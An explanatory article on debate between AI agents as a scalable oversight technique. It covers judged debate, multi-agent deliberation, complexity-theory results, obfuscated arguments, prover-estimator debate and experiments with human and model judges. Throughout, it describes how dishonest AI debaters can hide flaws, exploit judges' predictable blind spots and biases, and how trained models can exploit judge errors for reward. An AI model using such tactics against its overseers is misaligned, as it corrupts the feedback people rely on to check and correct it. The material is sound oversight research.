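# Debate between AI agents as a way to check their answers and make their reasoning self-critical

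## What debate between AI agents is, and what it is meant to achieve

Debate between AI agents is a way to check or improve an AI system's answers by having other AI systems argue about them. The agents are usually large language models, which are programs trained on text to answer questions, and they are often copies of one model given different instructions. One copy may defend an answer before a judge while another attacks it. In other versions, several copies read one another's work and revise their own. Researchers hope that this exchange produces a more accurate answer than the first one given.

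Debate between AI agents is meant for cases where somebody has an answer and no good way to check it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an internal model. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, but answers to most questions people ask AI systems cannot be checked this way. A reader who cannot follow a long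 argument must either trust it or ask someone else to look for mistakes, and in AI debate another AI does the looking. This relies on mistakes being easier to confirm than to find. A specialist may need days to find a sign error in a long proof, but only a minute to confirm one that a colleague has pointed out.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or check unaided. The problem is most pressing in training, where developers reward a model for good answers and so need to know which answers are good. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses how people can correctly reward the behaviour they want in systems that outperform them. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe the remedy in general terms as finding training methods that keep human feedback accurate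 by using the growing abilities of AI systems.

### Two practices with one name

In judged debate, AI debaters argue before a human or machine judge, who decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 for cases where the judge is less capable than the debaters. The debate is meant to inform the judge. A user could read it before acting on an answer, or a developer could use the verdict as a training signal.

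In group discussion, by contrast, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over multiple rounds and usually take a final vote. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely copied form of this method. The aim is to improve the agents' own answers, not necessarily to inform an outsider. Papers often call this "multi-agent debate", although *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) records the less confusing name "multi-agent deliberation".

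The shared name can make it hard to tell which practice a paper is about. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Of the 151 distinct approaches in those studies, 52.3% let the group decide the outcome and 39.1% use a judge, so the presence of a judge is not enough to distinguish multi-agent debate from debate for scalable oversight. In much of the multi-agent literature, the judge is one more component of a system that produces answers, and is often the same model as the debaters. In scalable oversight, the judge stands for a supervisor who is less capable than the debaters, and researchers want to know how well that supervisor does.

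The survey's criteria also exclude one-way feedback without discussion. That seems to rule out the shortest form of judged debate, in which one agent answers, a critic comments once and the judge decides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this arrangement, as well as longer ones, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Judged debates differ in how the debaters get their positions. Some experimenters assign each debater an answer, so one of them always has to argue for something false. Others let a solver write its own answer and have a critic look for faults in it. Elasky and colleagues also let their critic agree with the solver when it saw nothing wrong. A critic that may agree acts more like an impartial assessor than an opponent, so results from one kind of critic may not carry over to the other.

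### A flawed proof in five arrangements

Suppose someone asks a model whether every whole number n whose square is divisible by 12 is also divisible by 12. The model says yes and offers a proof. It argues that 12 divides n × n, that a number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, and that both factors are n, so 12 divides n. The step about factors is wrong. It holds for primes such as 7, but 12 is not prime. The number 6 is a counterexample, since 36 is divisible by 12 but 6 is not.

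Direct judgement is the simplest check. The judge reads the question and the proof and marks the answer without hearing any arguments. A judge who half remembers the rule about primes may well let the bad step pass. Researchers also use the term for a second procedure, in which the judge answers the question alone without seeing a proof. This measures how hard the question is for the judge, not how well the judge can mark somebody else's work. What a claim that debate "beats direct judgement" means therefore depends on which procedure the experimenters ran.

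In consultancy, the model that gave the answer also argues for it, and nobody argues against it. The judge may ask questions, but only the consultant answers them. If the judge asks about the step about factors, the consultant can reply that whenever 7 divides a product it divides one of the factors, which is true but irrelevant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has much the same structure, since a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

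Many experiments make consultancy harsher than this by assigning the consultant an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 to imitate a worst case in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They conceded that it probably makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Open consultancy, where the model defends the answer it has chosen, is the fairer comparison. The consultant with the flawed proof is an example of open consultancy.

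Judged debate adds a critic, which reads the proof and points out that the step about factors fails for n = 6. The solver may get a rebuttal, and the judge then reads everything and decides. The judge no longer needs to know anything about primes, because it can check the objection with one multiplication and one division. But the same critic could raise a plausible objection to a sound proof, and the judge would then have to recognize that the objection is wrong. Many flaws also take longer to demonstrate than this one, which can be refuted in one line.

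In a group discussion, three models might answer the question, with two writing the faulty proof and the third finding the counterexample n = 6. Each then reads the other two replies and answers again. The other two may accept the counterexample, or the model that found it may change its answer because they disagree. The three then vote on their revised answers, without a judge.

A majority vote counts the answers from the same three attempts without comparing their reasoning. Two answers are yes and one is no, so the result is yes regardless of the counterexample.

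*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises the relation between the last two procedures. Each of N agents gives a first answer, y₁,₀ to y_N,₀, and a majority vote returns the most common one. Group discussion adds T rounds before the vote. In round t, agent i sees its own and its neighbours' answers from round t − 1, then gives a new answer, yᵢ,ₜ. When T = 0, the procedure is a majority vote, so any benefit from discussion must appear as a difference between the votes before and after the rounds.

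Voting and criticism both work less well when the agents make the same mistakes. If every copy of a model confuses the rule about primes, a vote among a hundred copies will return the wrong answer by a large majority, and a critic built on the same model may find nothing to object to. These correlated errors are a practical worry because 81.5% of the approaches in the survey by Motger and colleagues included debates in which all the agents ran on one base model.

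### From a verdict to a training signal

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to explore reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model judges the answers that a model in training writes. The training algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The reward can come from a separate model that has learnt the judge's preferences, or it can be the judge's score itself, a direct version which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Because the score is only a proxy for correctness, a judge with systematic errors will reward answers that exploit those errors. The model in training can learn to produce such answers, which is called judge exploitation.

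Debate changes what the judge reads before it gives a score. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge model votes eight times on each exchange between a solver and a critic. Before penalties for things such as length, each side's reward is its share of the votes, so one side can gain only at the other's expense. If six votes go to the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

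When a program can check the final answer, developers can reward correctness directly, without a judge, a method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Debate is meant for the remaining cases, such as open-ended research or summarizing a very long document, but researchers mostly test it on mathematics, code and reading questions with known answers so that they can tell whether the judge was right. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues (2026) kept the known answers out of debate training and used them only to score the results. Such tests cannot directly show whether a method that works on checkable questions also works on uncheckable ones.

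### Measuring a judge

Accuracy has two meanings in research on debate. In studies of judged debate, it usually means the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. In studies of group discussion, it means the share of final answers that are correct. Studies of debate training often report both. The two can move in opposite directions, as when a solver gets better at mathematics while its judge gets worse at marking the answers.

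The judge also makes two kinds of mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. For example, two judges might each review 100 answers, 75 of which are right. One judge accepts every answer, while the other looks for faults and rejects some of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones.

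| | Accepts everything | Looks for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 75) | 75 | 55 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 27% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.47 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but the one that accepts everything is useless as a check. Some papers therefore report the measures in the bottom rows. In the formulas for these measures, a is the number of right answers accepted, b is wrong answers accepted, c is right answers rejected and d is wrong answers rejected. The F1 score is 2a / (2a + b + c) for right answers and 2d / (2d + b + c) for wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)). It ranges from −1 to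 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

False acceptance is usually the more harmful mistake in training. Elasky and colleagues observe that it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. A user who acts on the answer may weigh the two errors differently, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how easily they could get another.

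A judge is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they give an 80% chance of being right are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate their confidence before and after a debate, from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). This scale can show whether surer judges are right more often, but it doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, because a judge who guesses between two statements may reasonably report a confidence of 0 and still be right about half the time.

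### What "more objective" and "self-critical" can mean

Saying that debate makes a judgement more objective may just mean that the judge is right more often, which accuracy and the two error rates measure.

Debate may also make the verdict depend less on the judge's starting view. To test this, Carro and colleagues recorded what judges believed before the debate, arranged for about half to begin with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, and counted changes of mind in both directions. Both counts are necessary because a debate can lead people away from the truth as well as toward it. A verdict that doesn't depend on the judge's starting view can still be wrong, since judges who began with opposite views may all end up with the same false belief.

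Or it may mean that the judge responds to the reasons given, regardless of who gives them. Elasky and colleagues draw this distinction when they ask whether a judge treats the critic's speech as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise. In the flawed proof example, a judge who squares 6 and divides by 12 has checked a reason. Another judge might also reject the proof, but only because the critic disagrees and the judge assumes that critics are usually right. Trusting a good source can itself raise accuracy, so a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the judge weighed any reasons.

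In the stronger sense of "self-critical", a reasoner finds its own errors unprompted. For example, the model that wrote the step about factors would try it on 12 and 6 and withdraw it before anyone objected. In the weaker sense, a reasoner critiques its own work when asked, which is easier. Bai and colleagues instruct a model to identify ways in which its last reply was harmful, then instruct it to rewrite the reply accordingly. The model does find faults in its own work, but only after being told to look and what kind of fault to look for.

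In the weaker sense of the term, a self-critical reasoner accepts good objections and resists bad ones. Testing for this means measuring both how often the reasoner drops a wrong answer after a sound objection and how often it keeps a right answer after an unsound one. An agent that always concedes would score perfectly on the first measure but zero on the second. Du and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in their own agents, which they called relatively "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on instructions or human feedback. When such agents converge on one answer, an observer can't tell from the agreement alone whether they were persuaded by good arguments or were merely compliant.

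## The case that debate favours the truth

A debater who defends a false answer has to keep the whole story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based a training proposal on this difference. Their central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

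In the game, two agents see a question and each states an answer of its own choosing, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent can win only if the other loses, so neither gains by covering for the other's mistakes.

If Bob can refute every false answer Alice might give, her best policy is to give a true one. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that training the agents against each other would lead to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither agent could do better by changing only its own. They hoped that both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Developers would need the debate only for training, and users could afterwards take the opening answer.

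### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

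The full case for either place is a huge tree of points, replies and replies to replies, covering beaches, weather, cost and so on. The judge hears only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate two professionals' moves can still see from the final score who is probably better.

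Their example of counting prime numbers makes the idea exact, and it works on a small scale too. There are six primes from 1 to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
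| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up to the count above it, and then that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Because the two halves must add up to Alice's total, a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to choose. If she had said six, both halves would have been true at every stage, and she would have won whichever half he disputed.

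The tree has 16 endpoints, and the debate reaches only one of them. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds and still end with the judge testing a single number. Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because to know that the false half is 9–16 he has to know how many primes it contains, which requires an enormous calculation when the range is large.

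### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues generalised the argument with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

Working alone, this judge can decide only the problems that H(q) solves directly, which form the class P. If one agent may offer a piece of evidence x, the judge can decide whether any x makes H(q, x) return "yes". This is the class NP, which includes puzzles that are hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check. With an opponent, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that Alice has a statement x for which H returns "yes" whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every"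 to the formula.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. They include finding the best move in Go with a limit on turns, counting primes exactly, and running a simulation for an exponential number of steps. The proof takes only two lines because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every". Alice chooses the values after each "there is" and Bob chooses those after each "for every", so whoever is right about the formula has a winning strategy.

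The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge applies H without error. It also lets the mathematician choose H to suit the problem, whereas human judges' abilities are not chosen this way. The simulation must be deterministic. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose a series of accidents that are each plausible but together produce an extremely improbable result, and Bob has no single false step to point to.

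Irving and colleagues called these results analogies and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does support a more modest conclusion, that a judge may be able to decide a debate about a problem they can't solve themselves.

### An early test on handwritten digits

In 2018, computers could not converse well enough to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six.

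The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels. The debaters were search programs that ran 10,000 simulated continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. In the main version, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start. The researchers ran the game once for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for honesty only if the liar lost all nine games.

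| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The middle row is the closer comparison with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. In the committed version, which is in the bottom row and highlighted in the abstract, the judge only compares the two digits in dispute. In the middle row, debate added 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15.0 with six. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second, but only 51.0% when it moved first.

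Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

The experiment supports a narrow version of the central claim. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about what was in them, so the judge saw only true evidence, whereas a language model can also invent evidence. The researchers also tried a game with people, in which two players described a picture of a cat or a dog to a judge and could each reveal one pixel. Lying proved extremely difficult as long as the players knew the game, but the researchers played it only informally.

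### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins because he can tell which half is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest Alice can split a false claim in a way that makes the false part infeasible to identify. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the problem emerged naturally in experiments, which is a sign that some debates will tend towards it.

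Suppose, for example, that N is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each, and that neither debater knows them. A quick test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that N is prime, and splits her claim into two statements, that N has no factor in the lower half of the numbers from 2 to √N and that it has none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell which half of a range contains the smaller factor, he could find that factor by repeated halving, and no efficient way to do this on an ordinary computer is known.

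If Bob guesses and picks the half that contains no factor, Alice is defending a true statement and wins. He would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row to catch her.

For this question, Bob could present the quick test as his own argument, but other questions may have no such shortcut. The judge then sees a long argument in which almost any step they check is sound, while Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find the mistake, they will reward obfuscation, but if they side with Bob whenever he alleges one, they will reject every long argument, including the correct ones. In such cases the central claim fails, because the lie is easy to construct and infeasible to refute, even though Bob knows that it is a lie.

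### Making the debater write everything out

One reply is to require the debaters to write out the complete argument, down to steps that a human could judge, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) do in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their example is an AI system that drafts contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. It would be too expensive for lawyers to read every draft in full during training. If one debater justifies the whole contract in writing and the other points to the passage it disputes, a lawyer has to examine only that passage.

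In the mathematical model, solving the problem means running a program that sometimes asks for a human judgement. The program receives the human's answers but not the reasoning behind them. The debaters predict these answers from what they have learnt about people, and only the judge's questions go to a real person. Suppose the program takes T steps and uses S units of memory. By the theorem, an honest debater has a winning strategy that takes on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than solving the problem. The judge's own computation takes on the order of S log T steps, and the judge asks the human a constant number of questions, however large T is.

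The honest debater can win within this budget even against a liar with unlimited computing power, whereas in the 2018 theorem both sides had unlimited power. When human judgements vary from one occasion to the next, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The judge must accept a true claim with probability above one half and a false claim with probability below one half, and repeating the debate widens the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) also checked their main theorem for this case in Lean.

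The disadvantage is the length of the argument. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that no person could follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human could judge can be far too long for the system to write. In software development, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) write, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, to answer every plausible objection in advance. The 2018 protocol avoided this work by expanding only the part in dispute, but that also let a dishonest debater hide flaws in the argument.

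### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate goes back to expanding only part of the argument, but it changes who has to find the mistake. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and breaks it into subclaims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. He doesn't have to say which one is false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
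4. They debate that subclaim in the same way, with Alice breaking it down further.
5. Once a claim is simple enough, a human judges it. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each half a probability of 50%. Alice would have to untangle her own argument to show that one of these numbers is wrong, but nobody can untangle it, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says that 50% is too low for the lower half, she is as likely to be wrong as right.

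Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove that this works in general. For any Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth, and he doesn't need much more computation than she does. So on average, she can't find a subclaim on which he is significantly wrong.

The protocol makes it harder for an honest Alice to defend a correct conclusion. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of them correct, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. Those estimates are compatible with being certain that exactly one step is false, with each step having a 1% chance of being the false one, in which case the conclusion would certainly fail. To defend it, Alice would have to prove that 99% is too low for some particular step, and an error that small may be impossible to prove.

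The theorem therefore assumes that Alice can find a stable way to break down her claim, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on whether the conclusion is true. She needs only one such breakdown, even if many unstable ones exist. If she can't find any, she loses although she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider this the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Bob can still beat false arguments, whether or not they are stable.

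According to the paper's July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability by the probability of a subclaim given other subclaims, while the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. The three researchers who found and fixed the error are now co-authors.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice still holds only on average over many questions, so she may win with a few false answers. Bob's winning strategy can also depend in complex ways on Alice's, which complicates training because both agents keep changing.

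### Sampling instead of searching

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove both weaknesses with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Bob may object that her conclusion is too sensitive to individual subclaims, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for further debate.

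They give the example of a claim that counts as justified if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is unjustified, at most 49 really do, so she has misrepresented at least 17 of her 66 papers. Each time Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching her is at least 17/66 (about 26%). Ten such checks would catch her about 95% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single misrepresented paper could change the result. A random check might then have only a 2% chance of finding it, and Bob would need to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol lets him reject an argument that a single error could overturn.

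The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block still add up to at least 1. This smallest total is ρ, and Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse it, so those answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. With the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 on each gives ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 steps, ρ is 100.

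In a debate d levels deep, the chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρᵈ is 64, while a full search with 99 subclaims at each level would have to examine 970,299 endpoints. With ρ = 100 and three levels, ρᵈ is a million. A deduction in which every step is necessary therefore takes many runs to check, unless Alice can find a more robust argument for its conclusion.

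Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that if people are treated as black boxes that only answer questions, no protocol of this kind can use fewer than about ρᵈ human judgements on a given problem. They conclude that extending debate to more fragile arguments will require a different model of human judgement.

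Bob has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he doesn't have to know whether any of her subclaims is true, which raises the question of how much the opponent contributes. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) develops protocols with one prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are corrupted, or if those judgements have a certain algebraic structure. Robustness to corruption is a special case of low sensitivity, so some of the protection credited to debate in these theorems may come from using robust arguments.

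### How much the judge has to read

Even a debate that favours the truth would be of little use if judging it took years. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by Debate Query Complexity. For a yes-or-no problem, this is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the problem and the debate together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays its best. The total length of the debate doesn't count.

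Suppose that a circuit of 1,024 logic gates can solve the problem, with each gate combining two bits into one. In a technique called cross-examination, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her work or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge can then settle the debate by reading 13 bits: 10 for the number of the gate, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and three for its two inputs and claimed output. In general, a circuit with s gates requires the judge to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

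If the answer depends on all n bits in the problem, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. The main theorem shows that the judge's reading can be kept proportional to log n for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE that allows a fixed hint for each problem size. Debate can therefore decide almost everything it can decide in principle with very little reading by the judge.

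Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) give a figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit problem, however complex it is. This is log₂ of a million, the minimum for problems that depend on every bit, so some problems may need more. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the general formula gives an upper limit of 43. Both numbers are small, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. A person can check a logic gate at a glance but may need an afternoon to check a disputed step in a legal or scientific argument.

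Alice would also have to write down a trillion outputs, and the theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open whether so little reading is enough when the debaters have realistic limits, or when the judge is a language model whose workings they can't inspect.

### From theorems to trained models

The theorems apply when the debaters play well, but training may not produce such debaters. In 2018 Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why agents trained against each other should settle at an equilibrium. They worried about a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Making honesty a dominant strategy gives training a better target, but a model can still fail to reach it.

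The theorems also take the human judge's answers to simple questions as the standard of truth. Some allow for random variation in those answers, which repetition can average out. They don't cover a judge who makes the same mistake every time, and work cited by Carro and colleagues shows that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

It is also unclear how many real questions have stable breakdowns that a model could find. The examples about published papers and software are illustrations, and nobody ran a language model on them. In mathematics, the rules for combining subclaims are exact and both debaters accept them in advance, but in a debate about a medical treatment or a research plan, the dispute may be about whether the subclaims support the conclusion.

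Experiments with language models mostly use looser protocols, in which the debaters write a few paragraphs and the judge reads all of them. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish their own tests from the theoretical versions. The results of such experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

After training, no human judges the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose to trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't point out a flaw, and the 2018 proposal omits the debate at that stage. Either way, the user relies on the models applying habits learnt on training questions to new ones, so the published safety case for debate needs assumptions about training as well as a sound protocol.

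## The case that debate favours the more persuasive side

During training, the judge's verdict determines a debater's reward, so the truth of its answer matters only to the extent that it changes what the judge believes. Sceptics conclude that debate selects for whatever convinces the judge, and that the true answer wins only when it is also the easier one to argue convincingly.

Game theory can make this condition exact. Suppose an honest debater uses strategy x, a dishonest one uses strategy y, and v(x, y) is the chance that the judge picks the true answer. The highest chance the honest debater can guarantee, whatever its opponent does, is max_x min_y v(x, y). Debate favours the truth if this number is above one half. If it is below one half and both debaters play perfectly, the judge would do better to toss a coin.

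The probability that the truthful side wins is 1 under the idealised assumptions of Irving, Christiano and Amodei's theorem. For real judges, nobody knows it in advance, and it may differ between subjects. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) provides a mathematical framework for studying when debate favours truth-telling.

### Claims that are cheap to make

Refuting a false claim often takes longer than making it. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a bridge design is safe, with 100 words each. One makes five false claims of 20 words each, and each claim takes 50 words to refute. The other debater can refute only two of them. Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, where the honest debater can't find the flaw at all.

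Saying more seems to help a persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could earn bonuses. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further.

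The researchers then let 43 of these debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to replies of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds, which was close to the debaters' own pace. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

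Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the policy statements had no correct answer. The results show how much an AI can change people's views, but not that it could lead them away from the truth against an equally fluent opponent.

Proponents of debate can answer that both debaters are AIs under the same word limit, but an equal limit doesn't help in the bridge example, where the liar gains because lies are shorter than refutations. The rule for judging matters more. In the prime-counting game, one false statement loses the debate, so an honest debater could ignore four of the five claims and refute the fifth. A judge of free-form arguments can't simply adopt that rule, because catching one debater in a falsehood doesn't show that the other's answer is right.

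There is also some evidence that honest debaters have been losing because they argue poorly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters quoted from a story that the judge couldn't read. Most of the wrong verdicts came from poor performance by the debater with the right answer, who often overlooked a decisive quote. Skilled human debaters also didn't make the best use of the evidence in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which suggests that stronger debaters would produce more accurate verdicts. But the same paper acknowledges that dishonest debaters would get stronger too, and only further experiments can show which side gains more.

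### Judges whose errors are predictable

An honest debater can find and explain the flaw in its opponent's argument and still lose. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical mistake of its own, although the honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater got the judge to read it in a way that suited its answer.

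Mistakes like these are most dangerous when they are systematic, because a debater can then learn where they occur. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. A judge who assesses 95% of ordinary claims correctly could still get most debates wrong if dishonest debaters can usually steer the dispute to one of the other 5%.

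Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also made this argument in a 2026 paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. The paper is about judge hacking in recursive debate, in which debaters repeatedly split a claim into parts. According to Carro and colleagues (2026), who tested some of its proposals, it treats worst-case robustness as crucial. Good average accuracy is not enough, because the judge has to be reliable on any claim an adversary could reach.

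Debaters can sway human judges without inventing any facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique aimed at a known bias: an early framing, fallacious reasoning, jargon or extra length. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The techniques moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own.

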